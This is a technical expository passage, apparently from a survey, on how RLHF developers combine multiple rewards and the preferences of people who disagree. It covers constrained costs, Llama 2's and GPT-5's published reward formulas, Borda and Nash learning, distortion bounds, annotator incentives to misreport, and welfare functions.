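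One remedy is to limit the average cost of the worst cases. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested whether standard methods would stay within such a limit, using simulated robots that had to reach a goal without hitting hazards. The worst tenth of runs had an average cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average across all runs. The one method that stayed within the budget of 25 on that measure, with an average cost of 19, averaged 139 in its worst tenth and hardly did the task. Under stricter constraints, performance on this task collapsed before the worst cases came within budget. Several methods, including training with a lower budget, succeeded on two other tasks that limited a walking robot's speed. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that success depends on whether the policy can reliably produce runs that are both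 safe and successful. For a chatbot, that would mean that limiting the worst cases leads to refusals when no good safe answer exists, but otherwise sacrifices little.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares whole distributions of cost instead. For any level of cost, the trained policy should be no more likely to exceed it than the starting policy was. This stops good cases from making up for bad ones, but how strict the rule is depends on how safe the starting policy was.

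### Limits on each response

If a developer could enforce a limit on every response, they could get the optimal policy by deleting the responses that fail and then training on the other reward as usual. With a minimum of 3 and $\beta=1$, the policy would give B 95% of the time, C 5%, and A never. A language model can't quite do this, because it gives every possible response some probability, however small.

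A steep penalty below the threshold comes close. The developer trains on

$$r-k\,\max(0,\;b-g),$$

so that each point below the minimum costs $k$ points and a surplus earns nothing. With $k=5$, A's total falls to 0 and the policy gives it 0.09% of the time, compared with 14% under the average limit. C's surplus can no longer make up for A's shortfall. (The Inada transformation has the same kind of penalty below its threshold, but with a slope of only 2 in its main experiment.)

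A high enough first reward can still outweigh any finite penalty. A response at (20, 1) would have a total of 10 and beat B. If the first reward always stays between 0 and 10, the developer can prevent this by subtracting a fixed penalty of more than 10 from every response that fails. But a fixed penalty subtracts as much from a response just below the threshold as from a catastrophic one, and reward models make errors. If a response deserves 3.2 and the model scores it 2.9, the sloped penalty lowers its total by half a point, while the fixed one puts it below every response that passes.

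### What developers have published

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is an early example of a rule that switches between rewards. It had one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, both with scores between 0 and 1, and used

$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is flagged or } R_{\text{safety}}<0.15,\\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta then undid the sigmoid and standardised the result. On flagged prompts helpfulness had no influence, so nothing in this reward discouraged needless refusals there. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. A switch can also reward a response for becoming less safe. Suppose a response to an unflagged prompt scores 0.16 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness. The reward uses the helpfulness score, 0.05. If the safety score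 falls to 0.14, the reward uses that score instead, and so it rises.

OpenAI has published a product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. For safety-related prompts the reward is

$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with OpenAI's content policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has $s=0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. If a safe overview of a dangerous topic scores 0.6 for helpfulness and a curt refusal 0.1, the overview earns six times as much.

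Multiplying the two scores is a stronger safeguard than adding them, but it does not set a limit on violations. A fully helpful answer with a borderline violation, at $s=0.5$, earns 0.5 and so scores higher than the curt refusal. Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to maximise helpfulness within the policy's constraints. The formula achieves this only when a violation is serious enough to bring $s$ near zero, or when a safe answer can be nearly as helpful as the violating one. Both scores do have a meaningful zero, which a product needs.

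The test of the method used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In a controlled comparison, the model trained with the method gave safer answers than a model trained to refuse on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe answers on harmless and malicious prompts. The experiment did not compare multiplying with a sum or a limit, so it provides little evidence about whether multiplying was the right choice.

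Reports on more specialised systems show the same variety. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) covers a model that reasons about images, and *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) covers models that play characters. *RUBAS* (2026) and *SafeSearch* (2025) are research papers on training agents to act and to search the web safely.

| Source | Rule | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
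| *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* | Weighted sum | 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format |
| *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* | Minimum | min(format, length, diversity) |
| *RUBAS* | Gate | Rubric score, minus 0.6 if the reasoning is empty; −0.5 if the run doesn't finish |
| *SafeSearch* | Switch and gate | Ordinary prompts: correctness. Safety prompts: negative if unsafe, otherwise higher for more helpful answers, plus a term for safe search queries |

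All three KuaiRP rewards are 0 or 1, so the minimum, the product and a gate are the same rule, which the report calls a "conjunction of hard constraints". However, a response that fails one test scores no better than one that fails all three. If a model passes each test half the time, independently, about a third of groups of eight responses will contain none that passes all three. The responses in those groups all get the same reward, so they provide no training signal. A sum would have given partial credit, which is a good practical reason to start with a sum and switch to a gate later.

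The penalty for failing a gate must also be lower than any score a response can get after passing it. In *RUBAS*, an unfinished run gets −0.5, but a finished run with empty reasoning and a rubric score below 0.1 gets even less.

Little of this is public for the most widely used commercial models. OpenAI's formula covers safety-related prompts, but it doesn't show how the company combines rewards for other prompts or whether its later models still multiply rewards. Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published any formula for combining rewards in their current Claude and Gemini models, so outsiders can't tell whether they add rewards, multiply them, switch between them or set limits.

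## Combining the rewards of people who disagree

Every rule for combining rewards starts from separate scores. Developers usually have separate scores for criteria but seldom for people, because standard training pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward model to them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain the comparisons. Fitting this model combines real users' preferences by a definite rule other than adding up their rewards.

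### The rule hidden in a single reward model

Suppose 70% of people prefer response $y$ to $y'$ by 1 unit of Bradley–Terry reward, and the other 30% prefer $y'$ by 3 units. The average reward difference between $y$ and $y'$ is $0.7\times1-0.3\times3=-0.2$, so the sum of personal rewards favours $y'$. But the majority choose $y$ in 73% of comparisons and the minority choose it in 5%, so $y$ wins 52.6% overall. A single reward model fitted to these comparisons gives $y$ a reward 0.10 higher than $y'$. With a KL penalty weight of 0.05, training on that model multiplies the odds of $y$ over $y'$ by 8. Training on the average of the personal rewards would instead multiply the odds of $y'$ over $y$ by 55.

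The sigmoid causes this reversal. A gap of 1 moves a person's choices 23 percentage points away from an even split, and a gap of 3 moves them 45 points, so a preference three times as strong counts only about twice as much. Aouad and colleagues use an example of this kind and let the minority's preference grow without limit. Even then, $y$ wins 51.2% of comparisons. If the gaps were 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 3, the sigmoid would be closer to a straight line over that range, $y$ would win only 49%, and the reward model would rank the options the same way as the sum. Noisier choices can therefore be a better guide to total welfare.

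*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic case. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from students, most of whom have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out whether they can afford college.

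With more than two responses, the reward model ranks them by Borda score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another response drawn at random from those used in the comparisons. This is the Borda rule met earlier, since a response earns a point for each response it beats. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

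1. At the best fit, the average win rate that the reward model predicts for a response must equal the one observed. If the prediction were too low, raising that response's reward would improve the fit. So for every response $y$, with $z$ drawn from the responses used in comparisons,
$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\text{Borda}(y).$$
2. The left side depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$, and it rises as $r(y)$ rises. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

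The same thing happens when developers pool criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a single reward model fitted to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons combines the two criteria by Borda score, even though no one chose how to weigh one against the other.

### What the Borda score rewards

Consider three responses P, Q and R, and people who always choose according to their ranking.

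| Share of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | P | Q | R |
| 25% | Q | P | R |
| 15% | Q | R | P |
| 30% | R | P | Q |

Response P beats Q with 60% of the votes and R with 55%, so its Borda score, the average of the two, is 57.5%. Q gets 40% against P and 70% against R, which gives it 55%, so the reward model ranks P first. If we add a paraphrase of R that nobody can tell apart from R, P's score becomes the average of 60, 55 and 55, or 56.7%, and Q's becomes the average of 40, 70 and 70, or 60%. The model now ranks Q first, although nobody has changed their mind about P or Q.

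Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious weakness for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. A developer must then decide which answers count as similar.

The Borda score has defenders because it favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. Many would call this a good compromise, but critics say it favours bland answers. Some developers unintentionally switch to the Copeland rule by replacing the votes on each pair of responses with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many others they beat and ignores the size of each majority.

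Real reward models also can't score every response independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. If everyone prefers one response to another, the Borda score always ranks the preferred response higher. But when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, for some populations, the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference. Misranking that pair lets the reward fit the many other pairs better.

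### Why one comparison per person is not enough

If each person makes only one comparison, no method of analysis can reliably recover the sum, however many people take part. Consider a second population, in which everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$ by 0.104. Here $y$ also wins 52.6% of comparisons, but the sum favours $y$, whereas in the 70/30 population it favours $y'$. Both populations produce the same data, so any method gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them.

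If the chance of choosing $y$ rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, the win rate would give the average difference exactly. Halpern and colleagues state that with a curve of any other shape, including the sigmoid, two populations can have the same win rates but different total utilities.

Rules that account for inequality face a further problem, because one comparison per person can't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. If two responses each win half the time, everyone may be indifferent, or half the people may strongly prefer each one. In the second case, either response serves half the people badly, and a third response that everyone quite likes may be better.

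A second comparison from each person helps because it shows how consistent individuals are. Suppose we ask everyone about $y$ and $y'$ twice, and their errors are independent. In the 70/30 population, 70% of people give the same answer both times, compared with 50% in the population where everyone slightly prefers $y$.

However, two answers about one pair are still consistent with many different populations. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to optimise any welfare function, but their result assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response. Under that assumption, answers about different pairs give information about the same few weights. The data must also record which answers came from the same person, and a person's errors must not repeat from one answer to the next. Someone who remembers their first answer and gives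 it again adds no information.

People can also provide this information by choosing the best of three responses instead of two, which under suitable assumptions reveals almost all of it. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is.

### How much welfare can be lost

Even if comparisons can't identify the best response, they may be enough to find a fairly good one. Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by a method's distortion:

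$$\text{distortion}=\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under the trained policy}}.$$

A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(k(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$, where $k$ measures how consistently people choose. In Bradley–Terry units, $k$ is the largest possible gap between two of the same person's rewards.

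A simple population shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let $k=5$ and suppose there are 100 responses, one of which is special. For 2.5% of people, the special response is worth 1 and the others nothing. For everyone else, the special response is worth nothing and each of the others is worth 0.01. On average, the special response gives people about 2.5 times as much utility as any other. The few people with strong preferences almost always choose it, and the many with weak preferences choose against it slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every response wins half its comparisons against every other. The data therefore don't show which response is special, and a method that picks at random will nearly always miss it.

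With more responses and still weaker preferences among the majority, the ratio approaches

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

which is the lower bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for every method that sees one comparison per person.

| $k$ | How often someone picks a perfect response over a worthless one | Lowest possible distortion | Share of the best average utility that a method can guarantee |
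|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

Nash learning from human feedback, which needs no reward model, meets this bound, but ordinary reward learning does worse. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as ordinary reward learning in this analysis. The next table gives the results for large $k$ and unlimited data.

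| Method | Policy free to change | Policy kept close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least $k/2$ | At least $k/2$ |
| Nash learning | $k/2$ | $k/2$ |
| Ordinary reward learning | Between $k$ and a multiple of $k^2$ | Grows at least exponentially with $k$, or has no limit |

The right-hand column is closer to real training. Only the top-ranked response matters if the policy can change freely, but a policy that must stay close to the starting model has to spread its probability over several responses. The sizes of the gaps between their rewards then matter too, and the Borda theorem guarantees only the order of the rewards. The loss can be arbitrarily large when the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently, which is common in practice.

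These are worst cases, and they compare each policy with the best one that is equally close to the starting model. They don't show how much welfare a typical reward model loses. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend the standard method in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". They analyse a version of RLHF that clips rewards so that extreme scores can't dominate training. Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the follow-up doesn't come from a rival group.

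The framework also assumes the same $k$ for everyone, although people may differ in how consistently they choose. If they do, a method with low distortion can still give too much influence to more consistent people. Someone who thinks the worst-off users should count for more also has no reason to judge methods by average utility.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning compares responses in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. It looks for a policy whose responses people would choose at least half the time over those of any other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each pick a policy and draw a response from it, and the player whose response a random person prefers wins.

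For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, the result is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one response beats every other, the rule always chooses it. In the original table, P beats both Q and R, so the rule always chooses P. Adding the paraphrase of R changes the Borda winner but not this choice. Halpern and colleagues caution that this protection covers only exact copies. Even a tiny difference in how people judge two near-copies can change the lottery.

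Sometimes no response beats all the others. Suppose the 25% who rank Q, P, R instead rank them Q, R, P. P still beats Q with 60%, and Q beats R with 70%, but R now beats P with 70%. Each individual's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A single reward can't represent this cycle, because it has to put one of the three on top. The Borda score picks Q, although most people prefer P to Q.

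The maximal lottery gives P 40% of the time, Q 40% and R 20%. Against an opponent who always gives P, it draws when it gives P, trails by 20 percentage points when it gives Q, and leads by 40 when it gives R. Weighted by how often each happens, these margins average to $0.4\times(-20)+0.2\times40=0$. The same holds against an opponent who always gives Q or always gives R, so nothing beats the lottery.

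A language model has too many possible responses for developers to solve this game directly, so they approximate the solution by self-play. The model generates responses, a preference model predicts which ones people would prefer to responses from earlier versions, and training makes the preferred responses more likely. A KL penalty on both players keeps them close to the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues show that the guarantee of about $k/2$ still holds.

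Nash learning still doesn't recover the sum of the personal rewards. In the 70/30 population, $y$ wins most comparisons, so Nash learning picks it, as ordinary reward learning does. Nash learning limits how bad the loss can get, but a developer who knew the personal rewards could do better by adding them up.

### The sign estimator

No method can recover the sum for every possible population, but one may work for real populations. Aouad and colleagues assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. This means that for each person who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount.

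Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the option with the higher total reward. Let $t$ be the average lead of $y$ over $y'$, and let $\epsilon$ be one person's deviation from that average. Then $y$ wins a share $g(t)=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(t+\epsilon)]$ of comparisons. When $t=0$, people on either side of the average cancel out by symmetry, so the share is exactly one half. Since $g$ rises with $t$, $y$ wins more than half the time exactly when its average lead is positive.

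A reward model should therefore predict the majority's choice on as many pairs as possible. The sign estimator aims for this by minimizing the number of comparisons the model gets wrong, instead of the usual logistic loss. That number changes in jumps, which makes training difficult, so the researchers replace it with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training.

The usual loss goes wrong because it gives less weight to decisive people. Aouad and colleagues show that when rewards are weighted sums of features and feature differences follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward is proportional to an average of the personal rewards, weighted by the average variance of each person's choices. Someone who picks their favourite 95% of the time has a variance of about 0.045, compared with 0.197 for someone who picks it 73% of the time, and so gets less than a quarter as much weight.

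The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini received a summary of a real person's survey answers and estimated how likely that person would be to prefer one reply over another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. From these estimates, the researchers fitted a utility function for each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. Standard reward learning disagreed with the true average preference on about 12% of pairs, compared with 8% for the sign estimator, even though the utilities were not chosen to be symmetric. But a language model's guesses about people may be more uniform than people are, and fitted utilities are easier to recover than real ones.

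Symmetry also fails in the cases that worry critics of pooled training. In the 70/30 population, the majority's lead is 1.2 above the average and the minority's is 2.8 below it. The sign estimator follows the majority and picks $y$, so it would not have helped the students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant. It corrects the bias against decisive people when they are spread evenly across both sides of a question, but not when a small group has much more at stake than the rest.

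### Keeping groups apart

A developer who suspects that such a minority exists can fit separate rewards to different groups and then choose a welfare function. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts people into groups by their comparisons, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the policy to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off. To sort people, it alternates between assigning each person to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices and refitting each group's model.

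Aouad and colleagues used this sorting method to estimate the average utility of their simulated people. Two groups gave a better estimate than pooling everyone, but three or five groups did worse than two, perhaps because each group then had less data. The sign estimator was more accurate than all of these, and it doesn't require knowing who made which comparison. But this is evidence about estimating an average, and MaxMin-RLHF is meant to protect the worst-off group, which the sign estimator isn't designed to do.

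Maximin also depends on where the zero lies on each group's reward scale, and comparisons don't reveal this. In the 70/30 population, suppose we give each group's less preferred response a score of 0. Then $y$ scores 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, and $y'$ scores 0 and 3. If we ignore the KL penalty, the worst-off group does best when the policy gives $y$ 75% of the time, since both groups then average 0.75. If we instead give each group's preferred response a score of 0, $y$ scores 0 and −3, and $y'$ scores −1 and 0. The best policy then gives $y$ only 25% of the time, although nobody's preferences have changed. The sizes of the groups don't affect either answer, which defenders of maximin intend and utilitarians consider a fault.

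Some disagreements don't need a common answer. A model can ask users what they want, learn each user's preferences, or offer several answers. Halpern and colleagues mention the risk that personalised answers reinforce what people already believe. Personalisation also doesn't help when one output affects everybody, such as a group's joint statement or a rule for distributing donated food.

### A test of three rules on people

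Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind ran the best-known test of welfare functions with a language model, which they used to write joint statements for small groups of people in the UK. The people in each group first wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. From these opinions, a 70-billion-parameter model generated 16 candidate statements meant to be ones the group would agree with. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, based on that person's opinion. The researchers combined the predictions with a welfare function and showed people the statement with the highest combined score.

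To compare the rules, the researchers selected statements by the average prediction (utilitarian), the product of the predictions (Nash) and the lowest prediction (Rawlsian). Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the researchers scored these actual ratings by all three rules. If the choice of rule mattered, the utilitarian selection should have had the highest average rating, the Nash selection the highest product and the Rawlsian selection the highest minimum. None of the selections showed the expected advantage. The only clear difference was that the utilitarian selection did better than the Rawlsian one by the Rawlsian rule.

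Bakker and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian rule already raised the agreement of the strongest dissenters, which left little for the other rules to improve. The rest of the study supports this. Even on questions that divided a group, everyone agreed with at least one of the utilitarian model's statements about 41% of the time, and any of the rules would readily select a statement like that.

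Selection also had little effect. Choosing the best of 16 statements by the utilitarian rule raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by only about 13% compared with showing people a single unselected statement from the same model. Two rules that often select the same or similar statements would differ by even less, and the experiment was probably too small to detect the difference.

The reward model may have put the Rawlsian rule at a particular disadvantage. It learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person, so its training did not set a common zero point for different people's scores. The Rawlsian rule, unlike the sum, needs one, so it may often have protected someone whose predicted scores were low only because their zero point was arbitrary. The researchers say they assumed for simplicity that scores were comparable across people.

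The null result therefore shows that the choice of welfare function makes little difference when a model can find statements most people accept and selects from a short list using imperfect predictions. The functions may not be interchangeable under other conditions.

### When the rules diverge

A more recent study, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), found large differences in cases without an easy compromise. It used real choices from four sources, on kidney allocation, distributing donated food, trolley problems and replies from language models. It fitted a utility function to each person's choices and calculated how much each person would gain from a model trained by different rules, compared with choosing between the two options at random.

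The data on replies came from 2,387 people. Under both the utilitarian rule and standard pooled training, some of them did worse than they would have with random choice. The researchers then maximised the total subject to a minimum for each person. This protected the people at the bottom but lowered the average, and a higher minimum lowered it further. Most of the drop came from a few people whose preferences were hard to satisfy without harming others. As with other limits, the result is equivalent to a weighted sum, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

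In two of the four sources, the trolley problems and the replies, people often wanted opposite things. In the other two, kidney allocation and food distribution, they mostly agreed on the direction but differed in how strongly they felt. Different rules for combining rewards have much less room to produce different results when people agree on the direction, because moving that way helps nearly everyone.

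The study measured welfare with the same fitted utilities that it used to choose the policies, so a rule that guarantees a minimum level of welfare was bound to achieve that level. Nobody rated the resulting behaviour. The study shows that different rules can choose different policies from the preferences people reveal, but the experiment by Bakker and colleagues shows that a real system may not behave differently as a result. Users would notice a difference only if their interests were opposed, no response suited them all, and the personal rewards were accurate enough to identify who loses.

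The running example has the first two features. Ann likes A best and Ben likes C best, and the sum, the Nash product and maximin pick different responses. If the model could also write a response that scored 8 for both Ann and Ben, all three rules would choose it. Looking for such a response may do more good than refining the welfare function. A developer can measure how often one exists by sampling many responses and checking whether the rules select the same one.

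### Incentives to exaggerate

People who know that their scores affect a shared model may have a reason to misreport them. In the running example, Ben's scores for A, B and C are 1, 3 and 4, and A has the highest total. If he reports 0, 0 and 10 instead, the totals become 10, 7 and 14, and he gets C, his favourite.

People can also gain by misreporting their scores under other welfare functions. Under maximin, which picks C when everyone is honest, Ann can get her favourite, A, by reporting a score of 0 for both B and C. The lowest scores for A, B and C then become 1, 0 and 0, so A wins. Under the Nash product, which picks B when everyone is honest, she can get A by reporting a score of 1 for both B and C.

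Comparisons limit this kind of exaggeration because the most a person can do is choose the same response every time. If the minority in the 70/30 population always chose $y'$, the win rate of $y$ would fall from 52.6% to 51.2%, and $y$ would still win. The curve that obscures strong preferences also limits the effect of faking them, so a method more sensitive to intensity would give people more to gain by exaggerating.

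When people compare three or more responses, they have another way to cheat, which is to give false rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled training inherits this weakness from the Borda rule. In the table for P, Q and R, P has the highest Borda score, but the 25% who rank the responses Q, P, R would rather have Q. If they pretend to prefer R to P, P's score falls to 45%, R's rises to 50%, and Q wins with 55%.

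The same lie can also benefit the liars under Nash learning. It creates the circle of majorities described above, so the policy gives P 40% of the time, Q 40% and R 20%, instead of always giving P. The liars now risk getting R, but they gain on average if they prefer Q to P by more than half as much as they prefer P to R.

Random dictatorship picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite response. With the preferences in the table, it gives P 30% of the time, Q 40% and R 30%. Nobody gains by lying, because a false report only matters if the person who made it is picked, and then it can only give them a response they like less. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, if utilities are weighted sums of features, a developer can replace the lottery with a single model that gives each person the same expected welfare as the lottery would, or as close to it as the developer likes.

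The drawback is that the rule ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. If a few people care enormously about something and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite, the lottery usually follows the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of total welfare has no upper limit. The loss was limited in their four datasets because such extreme preferences didn't arise.

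Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, standard pooled training gives annotators no incentive to lie if people always choose consistently. This seems to contradict the warning about pooled training, but the two results concern different policies. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two responses with the probabilities the reward model predicts, and so behaves like a randomly chosen annotator. This corresponds to a KL penalty weight of 1 and equal starting probabilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a model that gives the response with the highest reward. At the penalty weights of 0.05 to 0.2 that developers have reported, training greatly favours the top response, so the incentive to lie returns.

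The risk that people will misreport their preferences depends on who supplies the comparisons. Paid annotators who may never use the model have little reason to lie. Users whose ratings feed into later training have more reason to, and an organised group could coordinate false rankings on a political topic. A developer who plans to learn from such users can't just collect more detailed scores and add them up, because people may change their scores once they know how the scores will be used.

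## Whether to average first or transform first, and how to train on the result

A developer who judges a policy by a non-linear rule can either apply the rule to each response and average the results, or average each reward over responses and apply the rule to the averages. With a raw sum, the order doesn't matter. The log-sigmoid and Inada methods transform each response's rewards first. MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward first and then takes the lowest average, and Safe RLHF also sets its limit on an average.

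Suppose policy P always gives Ann and Ben utilities of (4, 4). Policy Q gives (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) the other half.

| Rule | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, in either order | 8 | **10** |
| Add square roots for each response, then average | **4** | 3.16 |
| Average each person's utility, then add square roots | 4 | **4.47** |

Every response from Q gives either Ann or Ben a utility of 10 and the other a utility of 0, so transforming first gives a score of 3.16, the sum of the square roots. Ann and Ben each average 5 under Q, so averaging first gives 4.47, the sum of two square roots of 5. The order doesn't affect a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. With a concave function, averaging first always gives a score at least as high as transforming first, and the gap is larger for policies whose responses vary more.

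### Three places to apply the function

Longer tasks allow a further option. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes three settings from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several rewards at once. An episode is one complete run of a task, $R_t$ is the list of rewards at step $t$, $G$ is the list of totals for the episode, and $u$ is the function that combines them.

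| What the function is applied to | Objective | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected totals | $u(\mathbb{E}[G])$ | A firm that processes many videos a day and cares about average power use and delay |
| Each episode's totals | $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$ | A patient who undergoes a treatment only once |
| Each step's rewards | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t u(R_t)\big]$ | A car, for which many light knocks don't add up to one hard crash |

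If a chatbot gives one response and the reward models score it once, the episode has a single step and the last two settings are the same. They can differ when an agent works over many steps. Suppose an agent serves Ann and Ben for two days. The first plan gives Ann 9 and Ben 0 on the first day, then Ann 0 and Ben 9 on the second. The second plan gives each of them 4 on both days. Adding the square roots of their daily rewards gives 6 for the first plan and 8 for the second, so the second plan is better. Adding the square roots of their two-day totals gives 6 and 5.66, so the first plan is better. The daily version is right when a good second day can't make up for a bad first one, as with meals, while the version with totals is right for something people can save, such as money.

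Mertens and colleagues tried to show the difference with a simulated month of shifts, in which three workers of different skill shared three tasks that exposed them to toxins. One S-shaped curve penalised daily doses above 25, and another penalised monthly doses above 400. Training on daily doses kept each worker on the task that suited their skill. Training on each month's totals rotated the workers among the tasks and kept all three monthly doses near 400. Training on expected totals protected two workers at the expense of the least skilled.

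The last two results probably differ because of the training methods. Each worker's curve runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the limit, so a schedule with everybody at 400 scores 1.5. Giving the least skilled worker the worst task every day scores nearly 2 in both settings, because the curve is almost flat far above the limit and extra harm to that worker barely lowers the total. The schedule that looked fair was therefore not optimal even in its own setting. Mertens and colleagues used a different algorithm for each setting, ran each three times, and offer the experiment only as an illustration.

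### Diamond's objection and fairness before and after chance

Economists faced the same choice in 1967, when Diamond raised the objection to Harsanyi's theorem mentioned earlier. Suppose Ann and Ben need the same kidney equally badly. Giving it to Ann produces (1, 0) and giving it to Ben produces (0, 1). If society is indifferent between these outcomes, expected utility theory requires it to be indifferent between giving the kidney to Ann and tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

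Averaging first can express this preference, but transforming first can't. If we transform first, the square roots add up to 1 whoever gets the kidney, so their sum also averages 1 with the coin toss. If we average first, the coin toss gives each person an average of 0.5, and the two square roots of 0.5 add up to 1.41.

The later debate is about whether fairness concerns people's prospects before chance has played out (often called *ex ante* fairness) or what they end up with (*ex post* fairness). One difficulty with judging prospects is that if Ann wins the coin toss, the choice is again between (1, 0) for certain and a new toss, and a rule that averages first recommends tossing again. A defender can reply that Ben has already had his chance, but then the rule has to take past chances into account, which a model can't do if it chooses each response without any record of earlier ones.

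Judging prospects also ranks the earlier lotteries "together" and "apart" equally, although someone who dislikes unequal outcomes prefers "together". Adding transformed utilities for each outcome ranks them equally too. Taking the lower utility in each outcome and then averaging ranks "together" higher. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, "together" scores 0.5 and "apart" scores 0.

However, transforming first can override a unanimous preference, just as adding the logarithms of VNM utilities did earlier. If the numbers for P and Q are VNM utilities, Ann and Ben both prefer Q, but adding the square roots for each response picks P. Averaging first never overrides a unanimous preference of this kind, but society's preferences then no longer satisfy expected utility theory. A weighted sum respects these unanimous preferences and satisfies expected utility theory, as Harsanyi's theorem implies.

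For a language model, averaging first makes sense when each person receives many responses. If Ann and Ben each use an assistant a thousand times, chance evens out and each gets close to 5 per response under Q. Averaging first makes less sense when the average is over different people in a group, because a good answer to one member doesn't help another who got a bad one. It makes little sense for a one-off decision such as a joint statement, unless one shares Diamond's view that a fair chance has value in itself.

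When the rewards measure different criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, good responses can hide bad ones if each reward is averaged across responses first. A limit on an average has the same weakness. A developer who wants every response to be both helpful and harmless should therefore transform the rewards for each response before averaging.

### The best case for the weighted sum

When a developer averages first, there is a strong argument that non-linear welfare functions add nothing that a weighted sum couldn't. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's average rewards, and let $W(J_1,J_2)$ be any smooth function that rises with both.

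1. Take two policies, and follow the first with probability $t$ and the second otherwise. The averages of this mixture lie on the straight line between the averages of the two policies. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex, which means that it contains the whole line between any two of its points.
2. Let $J^*$ be the achievable point with the highest $W$, and let $J$ be any other achievable point. Moving a small fraction $t$ of the way from $J^*$ to $J$ changes $W$ by about
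$$t\,\big[w_1(J_1-J_1^*)+w_2(J_2-J_2^*)\big],$$
where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the slopes of $W$ at $J^*$.
3. Every point along the way is achievable, so the change can't be positive. Therefore $w_1J_1+w_2J_2\le w_1J_1^*+w_2J_2^*$.

The policy that is best under $W$ also maximises a weighted sum of the two averages, with weights equal to the slopes of $W$ at the optimum. If $W$ is concave, any policy that maximises the sum weighted by the slopes of $W$ at that policy's own averages is also best under $W$. Maximin has no slope where the two averages are equal, but because the achievable set is convex, its choice still maximises the sum for some weights.

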